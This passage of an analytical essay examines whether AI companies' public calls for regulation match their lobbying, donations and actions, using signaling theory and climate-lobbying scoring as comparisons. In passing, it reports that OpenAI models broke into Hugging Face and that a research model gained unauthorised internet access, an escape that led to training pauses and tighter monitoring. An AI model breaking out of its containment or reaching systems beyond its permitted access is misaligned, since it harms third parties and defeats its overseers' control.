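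The leak doesn't prove that Amodei's public statements were insincere. A lobbyist may circulate a modest bill because a Republican Congress might pass it. Six weeks later, Amodei also published a more demanding outline. But a bill from a company known for safety can set the upper limit of what legislators think is reasonable, so Anthropic's draft risked weakening a stricter bill that already had support from both parties.

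OpenAI had moved in the other direction on 15 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told legislators that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, though it had backed state legislation before. The change came two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, when opposing audits would have been hard to defend. Because it had endorsed only parts of the bill, OpenAI also remained free to oppose the rest.

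### Election money

The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* reports that six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, hired 307 federal lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026. Some of these companies and their executives also funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

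The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides stricter state laws. By December it had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

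The rival network, Public First, says it wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that the network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by October. Anthropic employees gave it about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation on condition that none of it was spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), though a gift like this can free other donations for campaigning.

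The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent at least $13 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then became more cautious as the public turned against data centres and worried about jobs. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future did make one large bet, about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, AI super PACs spent $79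 million on congressional races in all. Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. In October even Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

This spending is awkward for OpenAI, although Brockman's gifts were personal and so don't establish the company's policy. He helped pay for a campaign against one of the legislators who wrote a law that OpenAI had welcomed, and in November he joined Altman in proposing limits on how capable AI may become. Leading the Future says it supports "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). That could be compatible with Brockman's proposal, but the network's strategists have said they mean to counter people who want to slow AI down.

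Anthropic's spending fits its public position better, since the candidates it helped generally favour regulation. But Citation Needed notes that critics suspect the policies Anthropic promotes would benefit its business.

Meta spent mostly at the state level. It has put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs, according to Quartz, and Brian Rice, its vice president for public policy, cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" as the reason. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that more than $20 million in AI industry money had reached state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter about pacing AI, but the company has otherwise seldom asked for limits, so its lobbying mostly matches its public statements.

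Google is harder to judge. Demis Hassabis published his own plan for regulation and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. But Hassabis runs one division of a company that had argued for lighter duties in Europe and objected to SB 1047.

### What the companies gave up

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped some of its AI training for two weeks. In August it said that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it improved its monitoring and made it harder for models to reach the internet. The company cited both the intrusion and Astra, an unreleased model that posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

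OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of the episode, says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

No law required either pause, and OpenAI lost research time during each while its competitors kept working. The pauses are better evidence of concern than another open letter would have been. They also show that a company can stop on its own for a couple of weeks, despite the competitive pressure executives often cite. But OpenAI was repairing its own failures, and another escape could have harmed it far more than the delay did. We also can't infer from a two-week repair whether it would accept a year of slower progress.

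In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's most expensive decision was to refuse to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

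Anthropic risked government contracts and the goodwill of an administration that could hurt it in other ways, so the refusal is strong evidence that it will sometimes put its principles before its income. But the dispute may also have improved its reputation with customers and staff. Its revenue still grew, from an annual rate of $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The restrictions concerned how a customer could use Anthropic's models, not how fast it could build them. Its decision to hold back Mythos in April is more relevant to the speed of development, though the company was soon selling stronger models.

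There is less evidence of this kind for the other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have supported some safety measures, including the White House accord in September, but none is known to have stopped a major training run because of its own warnings. Musk's conduct fits his statements worst. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI, a new competitor, that July.

### Is it regulatory capture?

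Trump's former AI chief David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to bring about strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open models (models that anyone can download and run). Sacks is making two claims, one about Anthropic's motives and one about the rules' effects, and either could be true without the other.

The evidence about motive is weak. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast in August that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't personally denied it. Even if Amodei did predict this, it wouldn't show that Anthropic wants regulation in order to become dominant.

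The leaked draft doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. It let evaluators certify themselves, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals with paperwork would want expensive audits and demanding standards. The draft looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules and protect Anthropic from officials, which is a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks describes.

Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning of disaster. In his view, Amodei consistently asks the government to require what Anthropic already does, which would give the company an advantage over competitors that had to catch up.

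Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent. If the company pays them as well as its own engineers, they depend on its money, and if they earn much less, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but the law requires the banks to admit them and the government can impose large fines. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators mandatory, which answers part of this objection but not the part about pay.

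Sacks fears that Anthropic will get too much regulation, while Karpf fears that it will get too little. Timothy Noah is closer to Karpf. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Timothy Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves. The leaked draft is a good example of a company writing its own rules, although Congress hasn't adopted it.

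Companies could also influence regulators by supplying most of the technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. But the study didn't cover private meetings or draft bills, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to make the requests described above.

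A rule's effect on smaller firms depends mainly on whom it covers, whatever Anthropic wants. Amodei says Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or models well behind the best ones. The state bills support his claim. For example, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have no obligations under the RAISE Act.

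Firms just above a threshold have more reason to worry, because fixed compliance costs would take a much larger share of their revenue than of Anthropic's. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the duties grow with the company's size, as the FRONTIER Act is meant to do.

Kahn argues that regulation may be worth having even if it gives large firms some advantage. Restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and most people want the rules. The analogy shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, because the cost of computing power already limits the number of competitors.

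A developer can't withdraw an open model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The government could order Anthropic to switch off a model that runs on computers Anthropic controls, but a similar order to the developer of an open model wouldn't affect copies that other people had downloaded. A law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban publishing the most capable ones. Anthropic, which sells access to its models and keeps the weights secret, would lose little from such a ban and might gain customers.

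Amodei says he wants rules that allow open models and address their specific risks. Exempting less capable models would do this for now. But if open models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, legislators would have to choose between allowing their release and being able to recall them.

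## How can an observer tell a request for regulation from reputational cover?

A signature on a letter, a lobbyist's draft and a halted training run are all evidence of what a company wants, but the strength of each depends on how much more likely a sincere builder is to do it than an insincere one. A sincere builder here means one that wants rules that would bind it, even if partly for profit.

### Why talk is cheap

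*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a well-informed adviser and a decision-maker want different things and there is no penalty for lying, the adviser can be believed only about rough categories, not exact values.

Suppose the danger of a technology and the strictness of a rule are both measured from 0 to 100. A regulator wants the two to match and thinks every level of danger is equally likely. A company knows the true danger but wants the rule to be 10 points looser. If the regulator trusted the company's exact figures, the company would understate the danger by 10 points, so the regulator can't trust them.

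But the regulator can trust a report that the danger is "above 70" or "below 70". It will set the rule at 85 in the first case and 35 in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 70, the company wants a rule of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which report it gives. If the danger is higher, the company prefers 85, and if it's lower, 35, so it has no reason to lie. A company that wanted the rule to be 25 or more points looser couldn't say anything credible.

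According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but it reveals nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed.

A company that wants looser rules is more believable if it admits to a serious danger than if it denies it. The exception is a company that gains from sounding dangerous, perhaps because the warning advertises how powerful its product is.

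Few corporate statements are pure cheap talk, meaning that the speaker could lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A vague open letter is close to cheap talk, while a statement to investors is closer to verifiable disclosure because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

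### Why some acts are more convincing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies a similar problem. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is, but able people may get a degree to prove it. The degree works as a signal if getting it takes less able people so much more effort that they don't find it worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to a builder that admits outside inspectors. Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth 10 to any company. A sincere company would lose 4 from inspections, mostly in staff time, while an insincere one would lose 15 because the inspectors would discover that it hadn't kept its promises. Overall, the sincere company would gain 6 by admitting the inspectors and the insincere one would lose 5, so only the sincere company admits them.

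If inspections cost both companies 4, both would admit the inspectors, and an observer would learn nothing about their sincerity. An act isn't a costly signal just because it's expensive. A large donation to safety research may show only that the company is rich.

### How far should the evidence move an observer?

Suppose 100 of 200 builders sincerely want binding rules, and 90% of the sincere builders and 60% of the insincere ones would sign a public letter. The letter would have 90 sincere signers and 60 insincere ones, so a signature raises the chance that a builder is sincere from 50% to 60%.

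Now suppose that 70% of the sincere signers would also back a binding bill in private, but only 10% of the insincere ones would. That leaves 63 sincere builders and 6 insincere ones, so the chance rises to about 91%. In odds, the calculation is:

1 × (90 ÷ 60) × (70 ÷ 10) = 10.5 to 1

Signing the letter multiplies the odds that the signer is sincere by 1.5, and backing the bill in private multiplies them by 7. A signer who refuses to back the bill in private has only a 33% chance of being sincere.

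These percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. An observer who started by thinking that 20% of builders were sincere would end at 72%, not 91%. If half of the insincere signers backed the bill in private because they expected the news to leak, an observer who started at even odds would end at 68%.

Multiplying the odds also requires each new piece of evidence to add information that the earlier evidence didn't contain. A second open letter adds almost nothing if everyone who signed the first would sign it too.

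### Seven signals

An observer can look for seven things that a sincere builder is more likely to provide:

- **A specific request that would bind its author.** A threshold, deadline or penalty gives other people something to hold the builder to.
- **Private lobbying that matches.** A builder that wants to stop or weaken a rule has to tell the officials who are writing it.
- **Trade associations and political donations that match.** Otherwise a company can praise a bill while paying other people to fight it.
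- **Outside checks with penalties.** These cost a builder more if it doesn't intend to comply.
- **A cost that the builder bears before any law requires it.** The cost should be one that an insincere builder would avoid.
- **Support that survives a real bill.** It's easy to support "regulation" in general, but a bill has clauses that someone will enforce.
- **Timing without a more convenient explanation.** A company may ask for a mild rule because a stricter one is about to pass, or because it has a product that would gain.

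The table applies these signals to the main cases. The entries are judgements, and for the AI companies they cover several years.

| Signal | Biologists, 1974 | Physicists, 1945–46 | DuPont, 1986 | Responsible Care | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, binds author | Yes | Specific, but mainly bound the government | Would bind it, but no figure | No targets | Varies | Yes, in 2026 essays |
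| Private lobbying | Matched | Matched | Mostly matched | Doubtful | Softer in Brussels | Softer draft bill |
| Associations, donations | Universities fought federal bills | Matched | Mostly matched | Association fought a security bill | President funded opponents of strict rules | Mostly matched |
| Outside checks | Accepted | Not tested | Accepted in treaty | No penalties | Backed audits in 2026 | Accepted, but weak in draft |
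| Early cost | Gave up experiments | Risked careers | Little | Some | Two short pauses | Held back Mythos |
| Real bill | Several opposed it | Backed one in 1946 | Backed treaty, resisted deep cuts | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly backed |
| Timing | No convenient explanation | Harsher bill pending in 1945 | Feared a stricter law | Feared a stricter law | Audits followed its own incident | Unclear |

Counting the favourable signals would be a mistake, because some of them rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft, for example, is evidence about both its private lobbying and the outside checks it would accept.

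The signals also measure slightly different things. The biologists accepted outside checks but scored poorly on their response to actual bills, because they wanted binding rules without a statute. The physicists are hard to score because most of what they asked for would have bound the government rather than the physicists themselves.

Early sacrifice seems the most useful signal for telling the biologists' letter from Responsible Care. Both groups preferred to write their own rules, but the biologists stopped work they wanted to do, while a chemical company could satisfy much of its code with paperwork.

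### Where to find the evidence, and how to fake it

An observer can read a public request at once, but may have to wait years for the private evidence.

| Signal | Where the evidence is | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, binds author | Visible at once in the text | Propose a limit that it already meets |
| Private lobbying | Leaks, document requests and archives | Back a bill that it expects to fail |
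| Associations, donations | Membership lists and filings, with gaps | Let associations or executives do the opposing |
| Outside checks | Terms may be public at once, results later | Choose a friendly auditor, or allow checks only on paperwork |
| Early cost | Often announced at once, but hard to measure | Present an unavoidable delay as a sacrifice |
| Real bill | Letters, testimony and registered positions | Weaken the bill first, or endorse it once it is sure to pass |
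| Timing | Pending bills are public, product plans often aren't | Make the request before anyone knows about the product |

Lobbying filings are of limited help. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of the year and OpenAI $1 million. In the next quarter Anthropic spent nearly $2 million, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) adds that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials. None of this shows whether the companies asked for stricter or weaker standards.

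The number of lobbyists makes it harder to follow them all. *Generative Influence*, a count by the American consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles.

Some influence doesn't involve taking a position on a bill. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mapped how large AI companies and governments bring about regulatory capture. One of the two most common ways was shaping how people discuss and understand AI, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The other was evading existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also mentions former policymakers who later work for AI companies.

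A trade association can oppose a bill so that a member company doesn't have to do so in its own name. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Google and Meta are members of the association. Membership alone is weak evidence of what a company wants, but the evidence is stronger if the company sits on the association's board or keeps paying dues without objecting in public.

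A company could fake any one signal fairly easily, but faking all seven would be hard, because it would have to propose a rule that bound it, lobby for the rule, fund the rule's supporters and submit to penalties. A company that did all this would give the public most of what it could want from a sincere company.

### When the signals mislead

A company can fail the timing test and still support a good rule, as DuPont did with the ozone treaty. Knowing a company's motives is most useful for predicting what it will do later, when the details are under negotiation or the rule stops being profitable.

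A sincere builder may refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal is only weak evidence of its motives. Suppose half of builders are sincere, and 20% of sincere builders and 5% of insincere ones would slow down without a law. If a builder slows down, the chance that it's sincere rises from 50% to 80%. If it refuses, the chance falls only to about 46%, because most sincere builders would refuse too.

Whether a company goes back on its safety promises is especially revealing about whether its request for regulation is sincere. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers wanted companies to honour the original promises regardless.

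The companies knew they had competitors when they made the promises, so although they can argue that pausing alone might achieve little, either they misjudged the pressure or they didn't expect to have to keep their word. A conditional promise could still be a useful signal if it specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The institute found that the companies defined none of this in their recent calls for a coordinated pause.

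Opposition to a bill can also mislead observers, because a builder who sincerely wants regulation may think the bill is badly written. Observers can check whether the builder proposed an alternative text that would restrict it about as much. OpenAI's stated preference for federal regulation in 2024 would have been more convincing if the company had also proposed a federal bill.

### Measuring the gap in climate policy

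Researchers have more experience comparing companies' public statements with their lobbying in climate policy than in AI. InfluenceMap, a nonprofit that covers about 600 companies and 300 industry groups, has the best-developed system. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, it gathers evidence from company websites, executives' statements, financial filings, news reports and comments to governments, including some obtained through freedom of information requests.

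InfluenceMap's analysts score each item of evidence from −2 to +2. For example, a company gets +1 for a statement supporting renewable energy legislation and +2 for an action such as writing to a policymaker in support of emissions standards. InfluenceMap collects evidence from the previous five years and gives the newest the most weight, according to its *Comments and Questions*.

The items feed into several separate measures:

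- an organisation score from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying
- a relationship score from 0 to 100 for its industry associations, which counts an association for more if the company has a seat on its board
- an overall grade from A+ to F that combines the two
- an intensity score for how actively the company lobbies, whichever side it takes

The intensity score is useful because a company can hold an admirable position on regulation and do almost nothing to advance it. Scoring trade associations separately also shows whether a company has left it to them to oppose the regulation.

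InfluenceMap says it takes no position on which climate policies are best. It measures companies against the findings of the United Nations' climate science panel and against proposals from governments carrying out the Paris climate agreement. For the investor group Climate Action 100+, InfluenceMap (2024) also checks whether companies report their own lobbying accurately.

Public commitments seem to be weak evidence that a company wants regulation. InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) compared the lobbying of almost 300 large companies with their promises to reach net zero, which means adding no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove. It judged 58% to be at risk of greenwash, or misleading claims of environmental virtue, because they had a net-zero or similar target but did not sufficiently support the policies needed to meet the Paris goals.

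The 58% includes two groups. Some 21.5% of the companies had grades between D and F, meaning their lobbying conflicted with the Paris goals. The other 36.5% had grades between C and D+, meaning they supported some climate policies but not others. The 21.5% figure is a better estimate of the share of companies that said one thing and lobbied for another.

The researchers also counted the pages on each company's website that used terms related to net zero, and compared the count with the company's lobbying score. The correlation was 0.11, so the page count accounts for only about 1% of the variation in lobbying scores. A page count is a crude measure of what a company promises, since a large company may have a larger website. But the weak correlation suggests that an observer can learn very little about a company's lobbying from how often it mentions net zero.

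Companies can change faster than their industry associations. In InfluenceMap's 2025 study of 200 EU-based companies, the share whose lobbying conflicted with climate goals fell from 34% to 14%. Yet only 12% of industry associations lobbied positively, up from 2% in 2019, according to ESG Post's *Corporate climate lobbying in the EU becomes more science-aligned*.

Other researchers examine the promises themselves. NewClimate Institute's *Climate pledges of leading companies are misleading* found that the cuts a group of large companies had promised by 2030 added up to 15% of their emissions, or 21% on the most generous reading, when the world needed a cut of 43%. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* reports that nearly two-thirds of the 2,000 companies on a Forbes list have net-zero targets, but only 7% meet minimum standards for a credible plan. These methods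 can expose an empty promise without lobbying records, but they can't show whether a company with a good plan is also fighting a law.

InfluenceMap can't see private meetings or hidden payments, and it doesn't try to measure whether a company's lobbying changed a decision.

### Scoring AI companies

Nobody seems to have built a full equivalent of InfluenceMap for AI, but several researchers have done parts of the work. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index comes closest. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, one of which covers each company's positions on particular bills, its trade associations and its links to super PACs. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies.

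The reviewers found that the safety message from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' behavior. The gap was clearest at Google DeepMind, where the reviewers contrasted Demis Hassabis's public warnings with Google's political activity. Anthropic got a B+ in the index's section on transparency and public policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−.

Policy engagement is only one of the ten indicators behind those grades, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give it. Another indicator is whether a company publishes its models' instructions. A company could therefore lobby against safety laws and still get a decent grade for transparency.

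The institute also isn't neutral, since it campaigns for limits on AI. One indicator it uses to grade companies is whether they have endorsed its own superintelligence statement. The reviewers include the president of Encode, an advocacy group that takes positions on AI bills. This doesn't make the evidence wrong, but it is a reason to check the records behind the grades.

Even a simple question, such as whether a company opposed a bill, can be hard to score. The sheet that the reviewers received lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on California's SB 53, but the reviewers criticised the company for opposing it. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety work, also lists OpenAI as an opponent. The sources seem to disagree about whether OpenAI's letter to the governor, which asked California to accept compliance with other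 frameworks, counted as opposition.

Stein-Perlman's record lists the positions of companies and their trade groups on five laws or proposals, but gives no scores. It is openly critical of the companies and presents Anthropic as only somewhat better than the others. Stein-Perlman has the impression that the companies oppose regulation more strongly in private than in public, but the record draws only on public information.

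*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) awards points for public evidence that companies kept their commitments to the Biden administration. Google, for example, got a point for reporting its model's limitations because a technical report had a short section on them. IBM got one for tools that identify AI-generated content because its main models didn't produce images or sound. This method shows whether a company did something it had promised, but not always how well.

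In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), Veronika Batzdorfer and Carlo Santagiustina came closer to measuring whether organisations express different concerns in different settings. They used the European Commission's consultation on its planned AI law, in which 348 participants both answered survey questions about AI risks and submitted a written text. They had a language model score the texts for concern about safety and rights and for the importance placed on explaining AI decisions, then compared the scores with the survey answers.

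Both measures were put on a common scale, so that the average participant had no gap between them. The 38 business associations scored 1.00 higher in their texts than in their survey answers, while the 15 public authorities scored 0.70 lower. Relative to other participants, business associations expressed more concern when they wrote freely than when they ticked boxes.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina warn against reading this as evidence of posturing. The language model measured how prominently a text discussed a danger, while survey participants reported how worried they were. An association might write at length about a danger to argue that a proposed rule was unnecessary. The two measures of safety concern had a correlation of only 0.03, so they barely measured the same thing. The survey answers also went to the Commission, so they don't show what the associations said in private.

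*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records objections to comparing AI companies with tobacco and fossil-fuel firms. Commenters argued that AI companies are more cooperative than those firms were, because they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. That is a fair reason not to assume bad faith. But a company can publish a safety report and also lobby against a law requiring one, and a lobbying score should detect that combination.

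Building such a score would be harder for AI than for climate policy because AI has no accepted target like the Paris goals. Analysts would have to decide which AI bills were good, and people who worry about different dangers would disagree. Analysts could instead compare each company's actions with its own public requests. For example, if a chief executive asks for mandatory outside testing, they could score the company's letters, draft bills, donations and trade associations by whether these support such testing.

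Any such score would still depend on when the evidence became public. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than four months before Politico published Anthropic's draft bill.
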